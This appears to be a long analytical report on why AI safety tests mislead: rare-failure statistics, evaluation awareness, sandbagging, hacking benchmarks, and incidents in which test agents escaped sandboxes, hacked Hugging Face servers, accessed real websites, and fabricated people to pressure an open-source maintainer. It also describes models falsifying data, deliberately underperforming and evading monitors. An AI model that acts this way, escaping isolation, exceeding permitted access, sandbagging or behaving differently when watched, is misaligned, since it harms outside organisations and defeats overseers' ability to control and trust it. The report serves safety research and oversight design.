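| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. But testers often make only a few attempts at the longest and most realistic tasks, so the limits are loosest there. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated network attacks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model AISI tested failed all ten. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of 26%, so another model could be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at this task and still have scored zero.

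A short conduct test can miss real misbehaviour in the same way. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

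### Independence and realistic tasks

The formula assumes independent runs, but an agent that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggested. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. With n runs in total, m runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the number of independent runs that the test is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

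If runs on the same practice network have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten networks give about as much information as 18 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 15%. One run on each of 100 networks would be far more informative than 100 runs on one network.

The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what the agent will meet in use. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably score about the same on more questions from that test, but real problems aren't drawn from a standard set. Criminals who attack hospitals look for the ones with the weakest defences rather than choosing at random, so an agent with a low average success rate could still succeed against the hospitals they pick.

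Even a perfect sample of tasks doesn't show how a model would perform with a different setup. In an early test that Barnett and Thiergart describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the first test thousands of times might not have revealed this, because extra runs reduce random error but don't correct for weak scaffolding.

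Published reports of failure are easy to misread. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, and the gap was growing. Only 21% of papers on models that can reason before answering disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. Yet *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

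Small handicaps in a test setup can together hide much of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a setup, such as its tools and prompts, each let a model keep 90% of its ability, it keeps only 39% overall. The effects overlap in practice, so this figure is only illustrative. But an overseer who reads that "AI can't" do something should find out which model the researchers tested, and with what tools, before relaxing any controls.

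### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that tests are useful but argue that developers should not rely on them as their main protection against catastrophe. Their argument has six premises.

1. Tests measure only what testers manage to bring out of a model, and no method can tell them how much ability remains hidden. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might even pick up the missing skills from material that it reads while working.
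2. To rule out misuse, testers must be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. They may manage this against amateurs. A government may have more money and expertise, and anyone with open or stolen model weights can repeat whatever the testers did.
3. If the model itself has harmful aims, outperforming human attackers isn't enough. The model may use abilities that no human found.
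4. Developers expect to see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. But the dangerous ability may follow too soon for the next round of tests, or both may arrive together, for example through a single improvement in scaffolding.
5. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations. A honeypot can expose bad conduct, but a model that ignores the bait may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap.
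6. Testers look only for dangers that they have thought of. A model trained partly on genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological threat that no human has considered.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a developer must act no later than when a test gives a worrying result. Waiting may be unsafe even when the results are reassuring.

### Replies to the argument

Developers who use safety margins don't need to know a model's exact limits, because the margin leaves room for some hidden ability and some further progress. This works if progress is fairly steady and the developer knows its speed, but estimates of that speed can change quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability from eight months to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two new models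 then beat that trend substantially.

If a developer underestimates the pace of progress, its AI agents can go from the alert threshold to a dangerous level of ability before the next test. A larger margin between the two would solve that problem, but no margin helps if a dangerous ability appears without warning signs.

Testers can also try harder to bring out a model's abilities. They can't establish the most a model can do, but for misuse they only have to do better than the likely attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle. Testers have advantages over attackers because they can use a version of the model without refusals and train it further on the dangerous task. Developers could partly check whether that effort is enough by recording how often, in the year after release, users got a model to do something dangerous that its testers had judged beyond it. If that almost never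 happened after serious testing, a model's failure to do a dangerous task in the next test would deserve more weight.

The best reply is to combine tests with other evidence and controls. A developer that isn't sure whether an agent could break into a network can keep it off the network, limit its permissions and monitor what it does. The developer would then have to be wrong about several things at once before anyone got hurt. This makes imperfect tests more useful, but it doesn't refute Barnett and Thiergart, who object to relying mainly on tests.

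The argument is convincing against treating a failed test as proof of inability, but less convincing as a reason to give failed tests almost no weight. If a skilled team tries for weeks to get an agent to do something and never succeeds, that is some evidence that an ordinary criminal would also fail.

### Arguments from inability

Google DeepMind has published one of the most carefully structured attempts to show that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The advantage of arguing from inability is that, if the argument works, the developer doesn't need to know the model's aims.

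DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation, such as how people oversee it. According to DeepMind's tests, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and a weakness in either is enough for the argument to succeed.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model could not reliably perform the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in actual use. The results on awareness showed the same pattern.

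Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, without anyone having to hide anything. An agent with similar access could do similar damage even if it scored badly on stealth.

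DeepMind did not make clear whether the "AI model" in its claim included scaffolding, long-term memory and tools, any of which could supply an ability that the bare model lacked. The conclusion may also soon be outdated, because situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers work to increase that awareness.

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the argument to decide on a release or only published it as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions. Their criticisms apply to any argument that an agent can't cause a harm because it lacks a necessary ability. The developer has to show that the harm requires that ability, and that the agent would still lack it with the tools and access it will have.

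### Evaluation awareness

A developer that can't show that an agent is incapable of causing harm may try to show that it would not cause any. The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with a customer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons testing before release has become less reliable.

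Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. They can ask the model whether an interaction was a test. They can search its answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested, usually with another model's help. They can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while working, for patterns associated with tests.

The methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. The newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better than Opus 4.5 at identifying tests when AISI asked, but it raised the subject unprompted much less often. The table also includes OpenAI's and Apollo's figures from the Astra system card. The last row comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the system card for Claude Mythos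 Preview.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, AISI's tests | Recognised the test when asked | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AISI's tests | Recognised the test when asked | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AISI's tests | Mentioned testing unprompted | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AISI's tests | Mentioned testing unprompted | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests | Awareness in written reasoning | 27.7% |
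| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, same reasoning effort | Awareness in written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Awareness in written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding work | Awareness in written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Awareness in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Several models, the original coding work | Awareness in written reasoning | 0.76% |
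| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's behaviour tests | Signs in internal activity | About 29% of transcripts |

Astra mentioned testing far less often in OpenAI's simulated coding work than in Apollo's scenarios, which is a good reason to base tests on real tasks. But the rate in the simulation was 9.6%, nearly 13 times the rate in the original work, so Astra may sometimes have recognized the simulation as a test.

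All rates based on a model's own remarks are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The breakdown for Mythos Preview suggests this is common. Anthropic's researchers found clear internal signs of suspicion in 6.8% of the model's turns, but the model mentioned testing in fewer than one in 20 of those. Their method also missed cases, finding no clear internal sign in about three-quarters of the turns where the model did mention testing.

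Other studies support both halves of this finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the internal pattern barely predicted which outputs did. The pattern might partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, which differ from ordinary chat in many ways.

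Donnelly and colleagues tested the internal methods more directly. They trained an open-weight model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. They could then use the symbol to check whether other methods detected the model's suspicion. They tried three families of methods, and none worked reliably. Models don't normally add such a symbol, so developers have even less to check their methods against.

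### How much awareness undermines the results

A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, it then became more likely to misbehave. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a different study, of open-weight models, in which adding or removing remarks about testing had little effect on the models' answers.

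In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra received 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still might.

Apollo was more cautious about its own tests because it had only three days with Astra and the model often suspected it was being tested. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against good alignment. The rate of 17 in 10,000 is a precise estimate of what Astra does in that simulation, but a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere, because it suspected a test so often.

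Anthropic did not publish the full results of testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. According to a passage from the system card quoted by Willison (2025), the model clearly recognised these scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real situation. Withholding the results was better than presenting them as reassurance, but it left a gap in the evidence.

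A test can still provide useful evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks arouse suspicion because they are unusual and the stakes are high. If they would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test may represent that use fairly well. Models also suspect tests in ordinary conversations. In one setup, Donnelly and colleagues' model added its symbol to about 15% of its replies to real users' prompts.

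A bad result deserves attention even when the agent thought its targets were simulated, because an agent that attacks only targets it believes are fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation before it attacked outside targets in AISI's test. It might have behaved better on the real internet. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped.

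A good test result is currently least informative when a model can tell that it is being tested, so better tests would help most there. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes it a research priority to develop evaluations that still work in that situation.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a problem for claims about ability as well as conduct. A low score is normally evidence that a model lacks a skill, but a model that has a reason to do badly may have scored low because it didn't try.

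*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an early example from 2025, in which GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed to pursue a long-term goal. Apollo had built the scenario, and the goals in a model's instructions strongly affected its deception. The result therefore shows that a model can deliberately underperform to keep its abilities, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

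Sandbagging is better documented when models are told to do it, and OpenAI's monitors failed to detect this kind of sandbagging in Astra. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbagged without being told to.

Passing a safety test is less reassuring if even some dangerous models sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, a model that passed the test had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models sandbagged and always passed, that chance would rise to 6.9%.

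Testers can respond by training a model on examples of the dangerous task, which may force it to use skills it had been holding back. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can write the examples, as with known software flaws. Such training can't reveal a kind of attack that no human has discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

### Do high scores mean real danger?

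Even when a model doesn't deliberately underperform and testers draw out its full ability, its score measures only how well it did on the test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill, is a good case for checking what such scores predict. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Epoch AI's June 2026 review compared the test scores with evidence from real software.

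Epoch AI separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index of exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic also found a large advance in its own work on real software, where the model was much better than its predecessors at turning flaws into working attacks.

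Some people thought, based on the first published scores, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos Preview was better. An overseer who relied on the first comparisons would have underestimated the released version of Mythos Preview.

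Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at what happened after organisations began using the model. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may be weaker evidence of a more dangerous model than it appears, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them.

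Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, was a harder test because people and AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools. One program isn't enough to settle the question, but the result is what we would expect if older models were already good at finding flaws.

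According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's clearer advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both can matter a great deal to a small team that has to check every report by hand, but a count of flaws found would not measure them.

A month after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, some security specialists thought the alarm about hacking had been excessive, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users' results depended heavily on how well people directed the model and checked its work.

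These reports are fair evidence of what Mythos Preview could do without skilled help, but poor evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone, because most criminals had no access. Epoch AI expected that wide access to models like Mythos would force organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. The reports are also out of date as a guide to current agents, since Astra can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step.

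The scores were good evidence that one skill had improved, but poor evidence of how much the improvement would change in practice. Developers could measure the practical effect better by giving the old and new models the same budget to search the same software, then counting the serious flaws each model finds and the hours people spend checking them. With equal budgets, any improvement could not be due to the new model having more to spend.

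### Acceptable safety

A developer has to compare a deployment's risk with a limit before calling the deployment acceptably safe, and Ziosi and colleagues explain that AI developers lack a stable scientific consensus to build on. Test results mainly help estimate how likely harm is, and only under the conditions tested.

If the coding agent from the earlier example completes 1,000 realistic, independent test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 50 tasks a day, that would mean up to 55 serious errors a year. On live servers, where each error costs $200,000, the annual loss could reach $11 million. In a sealed test copy, where each error costs $1,000, it could reach only $55,000. The test result might therefore justify using the agent in the sealed copy but not on live servers.

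Evidence from outside the planned tests can also change a judgement. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety argument state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it. For the hospital developer, that might be a single attempt by the agent to use a password it was not given. If the developer writes this down before release, its staff will know to reopen the assessment after such an attempt and will find it harder to dismiss as a one-off.

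## Oversight of the tests themselves

Suppose the hospital developer's safety framework requires isolation and constant monitoring for any model that can break into a hospital network. The developer tests whether its new model can do this by turning off the model's refusals and giving it a command line and a practice network to attack. If the model succeeds, the developer has run a dangerous hacking agent without the precautions its own framework requires.

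Any framework that ties safeguards to test results has this ordering problem. It mattered little while models were too weak to do much damage during a test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Hacking tests are especially risky because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times.

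### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it later adapted for its honeypot test. OpenAI had switched off the filters used in customers' versions, but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around both restrictions, mainly because they were looking for the benchmark's answers online. They thought Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers.

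Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

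OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, but it believes its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Someone also has to stop the test after an alert, and no one did so in response to the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped training and running the research model five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

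### AISI's July test

AISI gave the agents in its test internet access, so they did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a human attacker would have internet access too. AISI also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It then ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all.

In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent failures.

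That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

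### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of which happened during the company's own use of Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server with a basic security flaw, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

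Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier incidents, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during an outside partner's hacking tests. The partner had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four. Anthropic discovered the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, which shows that even a serious incident can go unnoticed for months without a live monitor. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

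### Limits on internet access

Anthropic now runs hacking tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that has no internet access by default. It asks the same of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

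AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI uses two independent layers of network controls for risky work, so that a single failure does not let an agent escape.

Anthropic also changed how it words the instructions. In the partner's tests, Claude wrongly believed it had no internet access because the instructions said so. This may have led it to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left the connection on.

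Instructions are only a partial safeguard because an agent may ignore them. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke and testing the emergency shutdown in advance.

### Live monitoring

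Anthropic built an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much safer than reviewing only a sample of transcripts after the tests have finished, which Anthropic had mostly relied on.

A monitor that steps in only when the agent leaves its assigned target removes much of the conflict between safety and measurement. It need not affect how well the agent does against that target, whereas a filter that stops the agent from writing attacks would spoil a hacking test. Testers should record stopped runs separately, because counting them as failures would make an agent that strays look less capable than it is.

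OpenAI found that the instructions and control software from ordinary ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testers could keep some of these protections on, provided they check that the protections don't also lower scores on the assigned tasks.

Monitoring may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers therefore still need isolation that works when the monitor misses something.

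### Redesigned tasks

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble seems to have come mainly from agents that were stuck. In some of AISI's runs, too, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But other agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

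Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and AISI is adding similar checks. During training, OpenAI is rewarding models when they recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop.

Removing every task without a known solution would make tests safer, but the best models would reach near-perfect scores sooner. Testers could instead keep those tasks and let the agent give up without a penalty.

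Clearer limits also change what a test measures. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in its replay with GPT-6 Astra, attacks on outside targets almost stopped. For a capability test, the change is an improvement. A conduct test also needs a version with vague instructions, because customers often write vague ones, but testers can run that version on a simulated internet.

### A written safety argument

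In September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a structured safety document before continuing a frontier training run. This addresses the ordering problem because a developer would have to defend its controls before knowing how capable the model will be. The proposal also covers training, where OpenAI's trouble began when agents first left messages for one another during a run in May.

The hospital developer's document might list the systems its model can reach during training and explain why the barriers would hold even if the model were much better at hacking than its predecessor. It should also state which events would stop the run. If OpenAI had listed such events in advance, the staff on call on 27 June could have followed a rule instead of judging unfamiliar behaviour on the spot.

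A written argument can still rest on a false assumption. OpenAI had tested the sandbox its agents escaped, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The argument is most useful if it assumes that one barrier will fail and explains what would then contain the agent.

### The price in realism

An agent tested without internet access can't download tools or read about newly published security flaws, as a real attacker could, so it may fail at something it could do in the real world. Suppose an agent breaks into 10% of practice networks offline and 30% with internet access. A developer with an alert threshold of 20% would miss the danger if it tested only offline.

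Testers can recover some realism by allowing downloads from an approved list, providing stored copies of web pages, or having language models imitate the internet, as AISI did with Astra. But a stored copy may lack the newest flaws, and a poor imitation may make the agent suspect it is being tested.

Anthropic still allows internet access when an evaluation needs it. It then works with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the agent oversteps its limits. A developer could run its full set of tests offline and repeat a small sample online to see roughly how much the offline tests understate the online results. Even the small sample would need a monitor that can block actions. At the rate in AISI's July test, an agent would overstep its limits in one or two of 20 online runs.

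### Provisional ratings

A developer could also rate a model before its first full test and use that rating to decide how closely to watch the test. The developer could base this rating on the previous model's rating, trends in capability, and quick tests of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

Suppose the developer's last model had a time horizon of 27 hours three months ago. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its next model should reach about 48 hours. This exceeds the danger level of 40 hours in the earlier example, so the developer would treat the new model as dangerous from the start. But if the 27-hour figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the forecast runs from 24 to 96 hours. A developer that always planned for the top of the range would give nearly every new frontier model its highest risk rating.

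Developers have already taken precautions before they were sure of a rating. Anthropic described its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Claude 4 You* from the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI tightened its controls for Astra before confirming the Critical rating. Both companies had some test results by then, whereas a fully provisional rating would be given earlier, on weaker evidence.

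*Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers can only infer a future model's abilities from the models they already have. Those inferences can miss sudden changes. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, cites an ability that emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training compute, and argues that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less. A checkpoint from a third of the way through training might therefore lack a dangerous skill that the finished model has.

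Capability trends are also a poor guide to how agents will behave, and checkpoints are more useful. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission as training went on. If OpenAI had noticed this at the time, it would have had good reason to tighten its controls before starting ExploitGym. Anthropic saw a similar warning in February, when Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of reward hacking. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

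A provisional rating helps only if the oversight it triggers covers the tests themselves. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so a provisional rating based on scale would have been High, like Sol's. That rating would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not yet monitor every test of models rated High.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose it costs $200,000 to isolate and monitor a model during its first round of tests, and these precautions would prevent 80% of a $20 million loss if the model broke out. A developer that overestimates the risk wastes $200,000, while one that underestimates it and skips the precautions loses an avoidable $16 million if the model breaks out. The precautions are worth their cost if more than one model in 80 would break out.

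Delay makes a wrong guess much more expensive. If the provisional rating also held up the release for a month, at a cost of $10 million, the developer would need to be about 64% sure that the model would break out. OpenAI's experience with Astra showed that such delays can happen.

A provisional rating should therefore trigger isolation and live monitoring, which take relatively little effort to set up and reverse. Delayed releases and stricter refusals for customers can usually wait for the test results. If the isolation isn't ready, the developer should postpone the test, because outsiders would otherwise have no protection except the provisional rating, which is a guess.

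Staff may also learn to ignore the ratings if high provisional ratings repeatedly turn out to be wrong. Giving each provisional rating an expiry date would help, because the developer would have to finish the full test and then confirm or lower the rating. A low provisional rating should never reduce oversight below the previous model's level, since a checkpoint may seem unexpectedly weak only because the developer tested it badly or too early.

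## Outside checks on developers' ratings

The company that gives a model its provisional rating usually gives it the final one too. It also sets the threshold and runs the tests. If the rating is high, the company has to pay for isolation and monitoring and accept delays. This gives it a reason to prefer a low rating, which can influence the result even if no one lies.

In the hospital example, the warning score was breaking into six out of ten practice networks. Suppose the model could break into 70% of such networks in a thorough test, but the developer uses last year's scaffold, limits the length of each run and allows only one attempt per network. Each choice saves money and is easy to defend. If each one lowers the success rate by a tenth, the measured rate is about 51%, which is below the warning score, and someone who saw only that result would have no reason to question it.

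Developers face pressure to test quickly. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

The leading developers' frameworks mention outside testers, but the developers decide when to use them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

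### Three kinds of check

In most outside testing, an organisation such as METR or Apollo Research gets access to an unreleased model through an API, which lets testers send it tasks and receive its outputs. Sometimes the developer provides a version that doesn't refuse requests. The testers could give the hospital developer's model a better scaffold and discover that 51% was too low. But they can't see how the company monitors its own agents or what those agents can access, and they work to the developer's timetable. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

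Governments run similar tests, and in the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. A government can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers and has legal powers that a private tester lacks. It doesn't need the developer's goodwill to survive, but its priorities change with its leaders. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) notes that the partnerships began under President Biden and that officials renegotiated them under President Trump.

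In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is the best way to examine risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. A copy of the company's internal systems made for remote testers would soon be out of date, and the testers couldn't easily check its accuracy. Working on site can also be more secure, because evaluators can use company laptops and the developer doesn't have to send them access keys over the internet.

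| | Outside testing before release | Government testing | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, through an API | Usually the model; more if the company agrees or the law requires it | Internal systems, staff and records |
| Independence | Needs the developer's permission | Independent of the developer, but subject to politics | Needs the developer's permission and works alongside its staff |
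| Power to act | Can publish if its contract allows | Can use existing legal powers | Can report to managers or the board, and publish if its contract allows |

Resident inspectors are common in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each nuclear power plant, and a US slaughterhouse can't process animals for food without a federal inspector present. An AI developer, however, can continue its work after asking its evaluators to leave.

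### The first embedded assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment does not appear to have covered what staff do after a monitor raises an alert. It was done once, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic refused to fix it.

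That summer, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. OpenAI set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could explain what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

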